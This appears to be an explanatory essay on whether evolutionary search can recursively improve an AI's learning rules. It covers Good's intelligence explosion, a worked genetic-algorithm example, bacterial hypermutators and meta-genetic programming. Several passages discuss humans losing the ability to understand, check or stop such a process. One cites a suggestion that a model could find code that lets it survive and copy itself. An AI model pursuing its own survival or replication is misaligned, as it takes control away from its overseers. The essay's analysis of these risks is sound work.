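# Self-modifying AI through genetic algorithms: can evolutionary search rewrite an AI's learning rules, and would its improvement escape human control?

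## The claim and how a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and makes the next population from the best scorers by copying them with random changes and mixing their parts. Engineers often use it to tune designs. Each candidate is then a list of numbers, and the score is a measure such as weight or fuel consumption.

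A candidate can also be a learning rule, the procedure by which an AI system changes its internal values in response to data. When the candidate is an entire computer program, the method is called genetic programming. Older versions used a random number generator to make changes, while in some recent versions a language model writes them. The term evolutionary search covers both. If the programs a search produces then help to run the search, the system is improving its own ability to improve, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. Some researchers fear that humans could lose control of such a process, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that debates on AI safety have paid too little attention to AI that can evolve.

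The fear rests on a chain of four steps:

1. Evolutionary search can change an AI system's learning rule for the better.
2. The changed system is better at searching for further changes.
3. The gains compound over many rounds.
4. Humans lose control of the process.

A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next. A search might find an excellent learning rule that doesn't help with searching. A better searcher might still find less and less to improve. A process whose gains compound might still run in a laboratory where somebody can switch it off.

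### Where the compounding step comes from

The idea that gains would compound comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, or 1966 in some bibliographies). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had already sketched the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he thought that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give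 the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a version of the argument in *The Singularity*. He starts from a machine, AI<sub>1</sub>, that is more intelligent than its creator, and supposes that each AI<sub>n</sub> builds an AI<sub>n+1</sub> significantly more intelligent than itself. If each step multiplies intelligence by at least some fixed ratio, the series eventually passes any given level. The argument's weak point is that it depends almost entirely on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or intelligence might be a poor guide to design ability.

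Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how the size of the gain changes from one generation to the next. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the system is more than a hundred times as capable after 49 generations as it was at the start. In Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, a 10% gain is followed by a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The system keeps improving, but its total gain never exceeds about 21%. Proof that a system has improved itself once, or even ten times, is therefore not enough to tell whether it is on the way to an explosion.

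*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) had already compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical" and respond to an idea with less than one idea on average, while a few are supercritical and go on to produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He admitted that the comparison was a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

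Good's argument does not automatically apply to genetic algorithms, because his machine designs its successor by understanding the problem, and a genetic algorithm has no understanding. But Chalmers notes that the recursive path need not, in principle, begin at human level. In a footnote, he allows that biological evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". In that version, an explosion requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose growth comes with at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. For genetic algorithms, the natural candidate is the ability to search for better searchers. A population that improves only at chess would not qualify, because its progress would not make it better at producing stronger chess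 players.

### One generation, step by step

Turing also described something close to a genetic algorithm. He proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then to educate it. The first child machine was unlikely to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In today's terms, the education is an inner loop, in which one candidate learns a task, and the succession of child machines is an outer loop, in which evolution acts on the candidates. Turing hoped that this would go faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. He argued that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that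 would fix it. This describes recent versions, in which a language model proposes the changes, better than it describes most of the work in between.

The computer scientist John Holland developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and set out its theory in a 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He wrote in *Genetic Algorithms*, a later account for general readers, that earlier attempts to evolve programs had fared poorly because they relied on mutation and left out mating.

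In his version, each candidate has a genome, a description stored as a string of 0s and 1s that the algorithm copies and changes. Each generation begins with scoring, in which the fitness function tries out every string on the task and returns a number, which might stand for profit, error rate or points won in a game. In selection, the algorithm keeps the high scorers as parents and discards the low scorers. In crossover, it lines up two parent strings, picks a point at random, and swaps everything to the left of it. For example, the parents 110110 and 001011, cut after the second symbol, produce the children 000110 and 111011. The children replace the discarded strings, so the population stays the same size. Finally, mutation flips roughly one symbol in 10,000, and the cycle starts again with scoring.

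Holland saw mutation mainly as a safeguard against a population becoming too uniform to evolve. He gave crossover the larger role because it combines partial solutions that arose in different strings. Symbols that work well as a group have a good chance of staying together if they are close to one another. A random cut separates two given neighbours one time in five in a string of six symbols, and one time in 999 in a string of a thousand. Any cut separates the first symbol from the last. Computer scientists still dispute how much this explains the success of genetic algorithms.

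In one of Holland's examples, Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. A genome had 64 bits, one for each possible outcome of the last three plays, and its fitness was its average payoff in repeated play. The search soon produced "tit for tat", a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It later produced a strategy with a higher payoff, which exploited any opponent that could be lured into cooperating despite defection and went back to tit for tat against everyone else. Nobody had specified this bluffing strategy; it evolved because fitness was measured by payoff.

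### A learning rule that evolves

The same steps work on a learning rule, and a very small case is enough to show how. Take a system with a single internal value, the weight *w*. It starts at 0 and should reach a target of 2, so the error is *e* = 2 − *w*. At each step the learning rule changes the weight as follows:

*w* ← *w* + *a*·*e* + *b*·*w*

The genome is the pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* determines how strongly the weight responds to the error, and *b* adds or removes a fraction of the weight regardless of the error. The inner loop runs the rule for five steps with *a* and *b* held constant. The outer loop then scores each genome by how close *w* is to 2 and breeds from the best ones.

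With the genome (0.5, −0.2), the error at the first step is 2, so the weight becomes 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1. At the second step the error is 1, so the weight becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. It then rises to 1.39, 1.42 and, after five steps, about 1.43. Further steps would not help, because near 1.43 the increase from the error and the decrease from *b* cancel out.

The genome (0.1, 0) has the opposite problem. Nothing pulls it back, and with enough time it would get arbitrarily close to 2. But it covers only a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so after five steps it reaches 0.82.

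Crossover cuts both genomes between *a* and *b*. One child, (0.5, 0), takes *a* = 0.5 from one parent and *b* = 0 from the other. It halves the error at every step and reaches about 1.94. The other child, (0.1, −0.2), inherits the small *a* and the harmful *b*, and does worse than either parent.

| Genome (*a*, *b*) | Origin | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
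| (0.5, −0.2) | parent | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| (0.1, 0) | parent | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| (0.5, 0) | crossover | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| (0.1, −0.2) | crossover | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| (2.1, 0) | mutation of (0.5, 0) | 4.20 | −0.42 | 4.66 | −0.93 | 5.22 | 3.22 |
| (0.1, 0.45) | mutation of (0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

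A point mutation, a change to one element of the genome, can undo the gain. Suppose one changes the good child's *a* from 0.5 to 2.1. When *b* is 0, each step multiplies the error by (1 − *a*), so the mutation changes that factor from 0.5 to −1.1. Each step now moves the weight past the target and leaves it a tenth further away than before, on the other side. In the long run, the error shrinks for any *a* between 0 and 2 and grows for any *a* above 2. Selection removes this mutant at the next scoring.

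The last genome in the table is more troublesome, because selection favours it even though its rule is useless for anything except the test. It differs from the slow parent by one mutation, of *b* from 0 to 0.45, and has the best score of all six, with a weight of 1.99 after five steps. A sixth step would take the weight to 2.89 and a tenth to about 10.9. The fitness function happens to measure the weight just as it passes the target. Every weight in the calculation grows or shrinks in proportion to the target, so only a longer run would expose the fault, not a different target.

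The example supports the chain's first step, since evolution has improved a learning rule, but it doesn't support the second. The child (0.5, 0) learns faster than its parents, but nothing it learns affects how the algorithm picks parents, cuts genomes or makes mutations. The possible improvement is also limited, because the genome (1, 0) reaches 2 in a single step and stays there, which leaves nothing to improve on this task.

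### What evolution can change

An evolutionary search can change a system's values, its learning rule, or the search procedure itself. Changing the values would mean evolving *w* directly in the example, with no learning at all, or evolving the connection strengths in a neural network. The search in the example changed the learning rule by evolving *a* and *b*. The search procedure includes how large the mutations are, where crossover cuts, which candidates become parents, and how the scoring works. Only a change to the search procedure alters how the next change comes about, so it is the only fully recursive case and the only one that can contribute to the compounding Good described.

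A programmer could take a step in that direction by adding a third number, *s*, to the genome to set the size of the mutations in a candidate's offspring. A lineage with a well-suited *s* would produce more good offspring and spread, so the search would be tuning part of itself. The rest of the search, including the crossover, the scoring and the way *s* itself mutates, would stay as the programmer wrote it.

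A chapter of Holland's book already considers using genetic plans to modify how the genome represents a solution, which is another part of the search procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis went further and applied genetic programming to itself. But an ordinary genetic algorithm does not modify its own search procedure. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy classifies it as self-improvement, one level below recursive self-improvement, because it optimises software against a well-understood fitness function and is unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable. He knew of no working software at the recursive level.

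Reviews of current systems define self-improvement in similar ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) calls improvement self-referential when the optimisation machinery is itself optimised. Many systems that their makers describe as self-improving only partly meet this test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the criticism that current approaches hard-code the improvement procedure and vary only what it improves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents modify their own code and an archive keeps the successful variants. However, *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that the instructions for what to improve came from a fixed, handcrafted mechanism that the agents could not change. The newer system presented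 in that paper makes this mechanism editable too, which could make progress self-accelerating, though only in principle.

If a machine's rules already determine how it will behave in every case, how can it rewrite them? Turing answered that the rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and that other rules underneath them stay fixed. A program that rewrites every line of itself, for example, still runs on a processor whose instructions stay the same. "Fully recursive" therefore has to mean that every part of the improving procedure is open to improvement, which is a weaker condition than having no fixed part anywhere. The fixed layer gives humans a way to keep some control over the program, at least for as long as they control that layer.

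### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call self-modifying AI uncontrollable may mean that humans cannot understand the changes, cannot check them in time, or cannot stop the process. Each of these claims would require different evidence and a different remedy.

Failure to understand is the mildest of these and by far the best documented. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to know little about what goes on inside it, but to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Holland promoted this lack of understanding as a strength, since a genetic algorithm can breed programs that solve problems even when no person fully understands their structure. Yampolskiy thinks recursively self-improving code would likely be difficult or impossible to analyse fully. None of this amounts to a loss of control, because people use and test many things they do not understand.

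Testing takes time, and the search may produce changes faster than anyone can test them. If a search keeps a hundred changes a day and a team can review ten, ninety a day go unexamined. Even simple changes need testing. Anyone with a pencil can find the fault in the genome (0.1, 0.45), but only by running it past the fifth step, which the fitness function never does. Mathematical proofs would also have to keep up with the changes. Yampolskiy notes that a proof that a program is safe applies only to that particular source code, so each modification needs a new proof, although he suspects that a slightly modified program would be easier to prove safe than a completely new one.

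Most people fear being unable to stop the process. Turing had this in mind in a 1951 text, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which said that machine thinking, once started, would soon surpass human abilities and that we would have to expect machines to take control at some stage. Yampolskiy leaves open whether humans could pause recursive self-improvement at any point they chose, and whether it could happen in an isolated system at all. An ordinary genetic algorithm doesn't pose this problem, because it runs on someone's computer and makes copies only when that person has programmed it to.

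How hard a program is to understand is a poor guide to how hard it is to stop. The owner of a neural network running on a single server can turn it off even if nobody understands how it works. A computer worm may be only a few hundred lines long and easy for any competent programmer to understand, yet keep spreading for years because it copies itself onto machines that the people trying to stop it don't control.

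## Evidence from biology: what point mutation and crossover do

Holland modelled his algorithm on living things. Biologists have measured how often real genomes change, what the changes do, and how fast populations adapt as a result. Some of these measurements bear on whether random change can improve a complicated system at all. Others come from a long experiment with bacteria in which the mutation rate itself evolved. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, the programmer fixes that rate.

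### Point mutation in organisms

An organism's genome is a long chain of DNA or, in some viruses, of the related molecule RNA. The chain is made of four kinds of nucleotide, and their order specifies the proteins the organism makes. A cell copies its genome before it divides, and a point mutation arises when the copy has the wrong nucleotide at one site.

Cells copy DNA accurately because they correct most of their errors. In lecture slides on the evolution of mutation rates, Sniegowski (2017) puts the error rate of the enzyme that builds the new DNA strand at 1 in 100,000 nucleotides. Proofreading lowers this to 1 in 10 million, and repair after copying to 1 in a billion. Genes encode the proofreading and repair enzymes, so one mutation in such a gene can raise the mutation rate of the whole genome.

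Mutation rates vary enormously between organisms. RNA viruses mutate at about 1 site in 10,000 per generation and fruit flies at about 2 in a billion, according to *Adaptive evolution of transcription factor binding sites*. *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, gives about 1 in 10 billion for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium's genome has about 5 million sites, so each generation produces about one new point mutation for every 2,000 cells.

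Biologists sort mutations into harmful, neutral and useful ones by their effect on survival and reproduction. No single set of percentages holds for all organisms, because a mutation's effect depends on the environment. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* describes most mutations as neutral or nearly so, while *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* describes the vast majority as harmful. The disagreement may come partly from different cutoffs for "nearly neutral". Biologists agree that useful mutations are rare and that harmful ones far outnumber them.

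According to the yeast paper, the geneticist Sturtevant asked in 1937 why natural selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. Biologists now have several answers. Lineages that mutate more sometimes benefit from useful mutations, and accurate copying takes energy and time. A third answer, the drift-barrier hypothesis, is that in small populations chance can outweigh the slight advantage of a lower rate, so selection stops improving accuracy at some point.

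### How much information a genome can keep

In 1971 Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before copying errors destroy it faster than selection can preserve it. In his simplest case, the best sequence makes *σ* copies of itself for every copy that each other sequence makes, and no mutation turns another sequence back into the best one.

Suppose that the sequence has *L* sites and that each site has a probability *u* of being wrong in the copy. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*uL*</sup> when *u* is small. For each copy a rival makes, the best sequence therefore makes *σ*e<sup>−*uL*</sup> perfect copies. It survives in the population only if this number is greater than 1, and taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

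*L* < ln(*σ*) / *u*

For *σ* = 10 and *u* = 0.001, ln(10) is about 2.303 and the limit is about 2,300 sites. At 2,000 sites, the best sequence makes 10 × e<sup>−2</sup>, or 1.35, perfect copies per rival copy and persists. At 3,000 sites it makes only 0.5, and the population loses it despite its tenfold advantage. Copying accuracy affects the limit much more than *σ* does, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of *σ*. Raising *σ* tenfold, to 100, doubles the limit to about 4,600 sites, while lowering *u* tenfold, to 0.0001, raises it to about 23,000.

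The formula creates a puzzle about the origin of life. With an error rate of 1%, which *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* considers optimistic for early molecules, a sequence can keep only about 100 nucleotides, enough to encode 33 amino acids. Better copying needs more elaborate enzymes, which need a longer genome, which needs better copying. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox. Life evidently got past it, perhaps with the help of RNA molecules that both stored information and acted as enzymes.

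After that point, the same circle could have run in the other direction, with more accurate copying allowing longer genomes, which had room for better proofreading and repair. If this is roughly what happened, it is the closest thing in biology to the compounding that Good described, because improving the search made it possible to improve the search further. On the drift-barrier account, the process reached a limit when further gains in accuracy brought too small an advantage for selection to act on.

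The error threshold is less general than its simple formula suggests. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that most studies of it consider only a single fitness peak, and that other assumptions about fitness can shift or remove the threshold. Harmless, or neutral, mutations also raise the limit. The version of the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* includes the fraction of mutations that are neutral, and if half of them are, the limit in the example doubles to about 4,600 sites. Crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean extinction, either. Eigen's calculation assumes an infinite population, which loses its best sequence but cannot die out.

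HIV-1 may be near the threshold. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* found that the error rate the virus can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the length of its genome, as Eigen's formula predicts. *E. coli* is far from the threshold, because with its error rate and the same *σ* of 10, the limit would be 23 billion sites, thousands of times the length of its genome.

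### What recombination adds

Recombination, the biological counterpart of crossover, combines parts of two genomes into a new one. Most animals and plants do this when they reproduce. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but many can also take in DNA from other cells.

Recombination helps mainly by bringing together useful mutations from different individuals. Suppose one bacterium acquires a useful mutation A and another acquires a useful mutation B. If the bacteria cannot exchange genes, their descendants compete, and whichever lineage wins eliminates the other's mutation. The population can then have both mutations only if the lost one occurs again in the winning lineage. With recombination, a single exchange between the two lineages can produce a genome with both.

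Recombination also separates useful mutations from harmful ones. A useful mutation often arises in a genome that already has slightly harmful ones, and in a lineage without recombination they stay together. Recombination can produce offspring that inherit the useful mutation without the harmful ones.

Crossover can also break up a combination that works. In the previous section, the genome (0.5, 0) brought the weight within 0.06 of its target after five steps, and (0.1, 0.45) brought it within 0.01. If they cross, one child is (0.1, 0), which misses by 1.18, and the other is (0.5, 0.45), which overshoots by 2.52. A *b* of 0.45 scores well only with a small *a*, so swapping the *b* values produces two worse genomes. Crossover helped earlier because *b* = 0 was better than *b* = −0.2 whichever *a* came with it.

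Organisms limit this damage by keeping genes on chromosomes, where neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* mentions this as one possible reason why chromosomes evolved, since genes that complement each other end up in the same offspring. In the laboratory, recombination can do more good than harm. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, cite experiments in which *E. coli* engineered to recombine constantly and to mutate more often adapted faster than ordinary strains.

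### Bacteria that changed their own mutation rate

The long-term evolution experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium every day, and the cells multiply for about 6.7 generations before they run out of glucose. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, so new mutations supply all the variation.

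By 50,000 generations, six of the 12 populations had become hypermutators, with point mutation rates roughly 100 times the ancestral rate. Each had a defect in a gene for repairing DNA or for breaking down molecules that damage it. The table lists the dates and gene names that Maddamsetti and Grant report, and the later changes in each population's mutation rate.

| Population | Defective gene | Generation at which the mutation appeared | What happened to the rate later |
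|---|---|---|---|
| Ara−2 | *mutL* | 2,250 | Returned to or near the ancestral level |
| Ara+3 | *mutS* | 2,750 | Fell |
| Ara+6 | *mutT* | 4,750 | Fell |
| Ara−4 | *mutL* | 7,250 | No clear fall |
| Ara−1 | *mutT* | 26,250 | Fell partway |
| Ara−3 | *mutS* | 34,750 | No clear fall |

Broken repair genes can spread even though they do harm. Cells that carry them, called hypermutators, have more defective offspring. The LTEE estimates that this lowers their fitness by about 1%. But mutation keeps producing new hypermutators, and they make up perhaps 0.05% of a population at any time. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next highly useful mutation, so together they have about a 5% chance of producing it. When they do, the repair defect spreads with the useful mutation because nothing separates the two, a process biologists call hitchhiking. After 14 rounds in which a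 useful mutation takes over the population, the chance that at least one of those mutations arose in a hypermutator is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or just over half.

A hypermutator that has won once is hard to displace. When hypermutators make up 1% of the population, they are as likely as all the normal cells together to produce the next winner, and at 50% the odds are 100 to 1 in their favour. Their advantage lasts only while large improvements remain available. In a constant environment, fitness gains slow, and eventually a 1% fitness disadvantage matters as much as any improvement still available.

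The population Ara−1 reached that stage. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss 2013) reports that the population's repair defect had raised its point mutation rate about 150-fold, and that two separate lineages later acquired mutations that cut the rate by 40–60%. The reversal went further in Ara−2, whose defect was an extra copy of a six-nucleotide repeat in *mutL*. Cells gain and lose such copies fairly easily, and cells with the original number had taken over by generation 42,250.

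These bacteria are a real precedent for evolution changing its own search procedure. The defective repair gene has the same role as the number *s* in the previous section, which set the size of a candidate's mutations. Maddamsetti and Grant note a continuing dispute over whether natural selection adjusts mutation rates because the adjustment is useful, and they consider hitchhiking the likely explanation in this experiment. Either way, the precedent gives little support to the claim that gains compound. A hypermutator produces more mutations, but most are still useless or harmful, and a high mutation rate doesn't make the next change to the repair genes any better.

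Hitchhiking also depends on the absence of recombination. Galeota-Sprung's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*, showed that conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA to another, inhibits the spread of mutator genes in an experimental population. Recombination separates the mutator gene from the useful mutation it produced, so other cells get the mutation without the gene. Similarly, if crossover in a genetic algorithm often separates *s* from the rest of a genome, a good value of *s* should get less credit for the offspring it helped to produce.

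Other experiments have tested how far a higher mutation rate speeds up adaptation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered four strains whose mutation rates spanned a 139-fold range and let eight populations of each evolve for 3,000 generations. On their measure of growth, fitness rose by 0.7 in the strain with the lowest rate, by 1.0 and 1.1 in the next two, and by only 0.6 in the strain with the highest. Most of the highest-rate populations that ended with low fitness had gained fitness and then lost it.

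Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern over a much shorter time in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*. They exposed 12 mutator strains, with mutation rates about 6 to 400 times normal, to five antibiotics for nine days. Adaptation sped up roughly in line with the mutation rate, except in the strain that mutated most, which adapted significantly more slowly than comparable strains under two of the five drugs. More variation helps until the population accumulates harmful mutations faster than selection can remove them.

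Some of the damage does not show in the environment where the bacteria evolve. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* reports that mutators lose the ability to live on foods that their environment does not contain. Selection does not prevent these losses because the cells never need those abilities. A genetic algorithm can likewise degrade anything that its fitness function does not measure.

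### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

Most organisms do not pass on what they learn, but an AI system can, because what it has learned is stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two cases in a mathematical model. A population faces two possible actions, and its best strategy is to choose each as often as the environment rewards it. The environment then changes, and the model tracks how quickly the population recovers its lost growth.

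Suppose the best frequency of one action rises from 50% to 80%, and one individual in a million already behaves in the new way. With selection alone, Lo and Zhao's formula gives roughly 70 generations before its descendants are common. If the others instead learn, and pass on half of the remaining correction in each generation, their error falls to about a thousandth of its original size in ten generations. The comparison somewhat favours learning, because the model leaves out mutation and assumes that learning always goes in the right direction. When Lo and Zhao give the search a wrong target, more search only takes the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

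*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* cites human culture and the uptake of outside DNA by bacteria as examples of inheriting acquired traits. AI systems could pass on such traits far more completely, which favours faster change but weakens the analogy with biological evolution. *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* argues that changes acquired within a lifetime can accumulate so quickly that they swamp the effect of natural selection. An AI lineage that improved mainly by learning would be evolving in only a loose sense, so mutation rates in bacteria would be a poor guide to its speed.

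Copying parts from unrelated systems resembles horizontal gene transfer, in which a bacterium acquires a gene from a cell that is not its parent, sometimes from a very different lineage. The bacterium gets in one step what might otherwise take many mutations. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises the digital versions listed by Müller and colleagues, including merging models, adding trained modules called adapters, and drawing on public code. These differ from gene transfer in degree, since a program can search a public library for what it needs, while a bacterium can only use DNA that reaches it.

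However, borrowed parts have to work in their new setting. Vulić, Lenski and Radman propose in *Mutation, recombination, and incipient speciation of bacteria in the laboratory* (1999) that once two bacterial lineages have diverged, a working repair system creates a barrier to recombination between them. In software, an adapter trained for one neural network is generally useless in another with a different structure, and a borrowed function fails if the program around it supplies the wrong kind of data.

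Mutations in organisms occur without regard to what the organism needs, although some sites, such as the repeat in *mutL*, mutate more readily than others. A language model, by contrast, can propose changes for a reason. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that such a model could predict what functions it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides them. Other generative models can do a narrower version of this. In *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy*, a model trained on earlier generations produces offspring with traits the researchers choose.

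If one random change in 10,000 is useful, compared with one in 20 of the changes a model proposes, the model's proposals need 500 times fewer tests per improvement. These figures are illustrative, and the gain depends on how well the model understands the system it is changing. A model may also keep proposing the same ideas, whereas random mutation will eventually try changes that no model would suggest. Producing more proposals has diminishing returns. In the most favourable case of Lo and Zhao's model, search adds to the rate of adaptation in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of variants per generation. Going from one variant to 100 multiplies that contribution by about five. On harder problems, the contribution levels off at a fixed limit.

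Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so mutations occur only where the search introduces them. Holland's rate of one changed symbol in 10,000 would put the error threshold at 23,000 symbols if the best candidate had a tenfold advantage. A programmer can escape that limit by storing an unchanged copy of the best candidate, and can then use mutation rates that would ruin a bacterial population. Bacteria in the wild have no such backup, though the researchers who run the long-term evolution experiment freeze samples from which they can restart a population.

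Genomes tolerate random changes better than programs do. Before their antibiotic experiment, Shibai and colleagues grew their strains for many generations under conditions in which selection had little effect. The strain with the highest mutation rate accumulated nearly 1,500 single-nucleotide changes within its genes and still formed colonies. A program with 1,500 randomly altered characters would almost certainly not start. Even one change in a variable's name can stop a program, and replacing a multiplication sign with a plus sign may leave it running but producing wrong answers.

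Random mutation of program text therefore wastes most of its attempts. Genetic programming reduces the waste by exchanging complete expressions instead of single characters, so the offspring are at least valid programs. A language model that writes grammatical code has a similar advantage. Neural networks are much less fragile than code, because a slight change to one of many weights usually has a slight effect. The learning rule (0.5, 0) is equally robust, since changing its *a* to 0.51 makes hardly any difference.

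Biology often has the advantage in testing, too. Every bacterium tests its own genome by living, and the 2-millilitre cultures of Sprouffske and colleagues had effective population sizes of 42,500 to 92,800. A computer has to spend processing time running each candidate. Lenski's bacteria go through fewer than seven generations a day, which is very slow compared with a laptop search over a two-number learning rule, but would be very fast for a search in which each candidate must train a large neural network before it receives a score.

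## Theory: whether evolutionary search can improve itself without limit

The mutation rates of Lenski's bacteria changed as a side effect of selection for other things. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, proposed evolving the search procedure on purpose. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), divides every problem into at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He wanted to go further and also improve the strategies for improving strategies. Yampolskiy credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement.

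### Genetic programming applied to itself

In ordinary genetic programming (GP), a programmer writes the operators, which are the mutation and crossover procedures that turn parent programs into offspring. Operators are also programs, so they can evolve in a second population. The operators that produce new members of this second population can evolve in a third. Schmidhuber (2017) calls the added levels Meta-GP and Meta-Meta-GP.

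| Level | What evolves | What it does | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Programs | Perform a task | Success at the task |
| Meta-GP | Operators | Turn parent programs into new programs | How good the new programs are |
| Meta-Meta-GP | Operators on operators | Turn parent operators into new operators | How good the new operators are |

The thesis mainly proposes a design. It reports a few experiments with a simple language that can refer to and extend itself, but Schmidhuber admitted that they showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely.

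Each level gets its operators from the level above, so the stack has to end somewhere. In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds ends it with either a fixed set of operators or a population that acts on itself. If the top is fixed, a person has to design it. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes this as usual in research on learning to learn, where people no longer design the learning algorithm but still design the algorithm that finds it. The paper proposes a way to do without an explicit optimiser at the top. For a population that acts on itself, Edmonds thought the same operators were unlikely to be best for varying both programs and operators.

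Edmonds tried two levels on a small problem. The programs had to work out whether an even number of their four inputs were true, using only AND, OR and NOT, and their score was essentially the number of cases they got right out of 16. In the ordinary version, 600 programs evolved under fixed operators. In the other, 200 operators evolved alongside the 600 programs, and a fixed set of ten operators at the top level produced the new operators. He ran each version six times. The best run with evolving operators found a perfect program after 36 generations and 28,800 evaluations, including evaluations of the operators. The best ordinary run took 93 generations and 55,800 evaluations, so evolving the operators roughly halved the number of evaluations between the best runs.

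Twelve runs on one problem are weak evidence, and Edmonds had to intervene to make the method work. In his first trials, the operators quickly destroyed the variety among the programs, so he removed some of the instructions that operators could be built from. When he later capped the size of the programs, progress stopped as soon as the population reached the cap.

He observed that operators equivalent to half of an ordinary crossover lowered the programs' fitness by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. A score based on average immediate gain would eliminate these operators, even though ordinary genetic programming depends on crossover.

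### Mutation sizes that evolve

Mutation size is much simpler to evolve than a whole operator. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, does not count evolving mutation size as true metalearning, which in his view requires a learning algorithm that can change its own code in arbitrary ways. But this simple case is easier to analyse mathematically.

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed self-adaptation, in which the search adjusts its own mutation size, for evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search that works on lists of real numbers. Rechenberg's version makes mutations larger if more than one in five improves the candidate, and smaller if fewer do. Schwefel instead put the mutation size in the genome, like the number *s* in the first section, so that offspring inherit it multiplied by a random factor. Both versions often find good solutions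 surprisingly fast.

They can also get stuck. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, studied a search that replaces a candidate only with a better one and shrinks its mutations after failures. Suppose such a search has reached the value 0, which is better than anything nearby, and the only better values lie between 10 and 12. Its mutations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which halves after every failure. The chance of landing between 10 and 12 is 4.4% on the first try, 1.5% on the second, 0.003% on the third, and practically zero after that. The search therefore has less than a 6% chance of ever finding the better values. If the standard deviation stayed at 5, each try would have a 1.5% chance, and at least one of 300 tries would almost certainly succeed.

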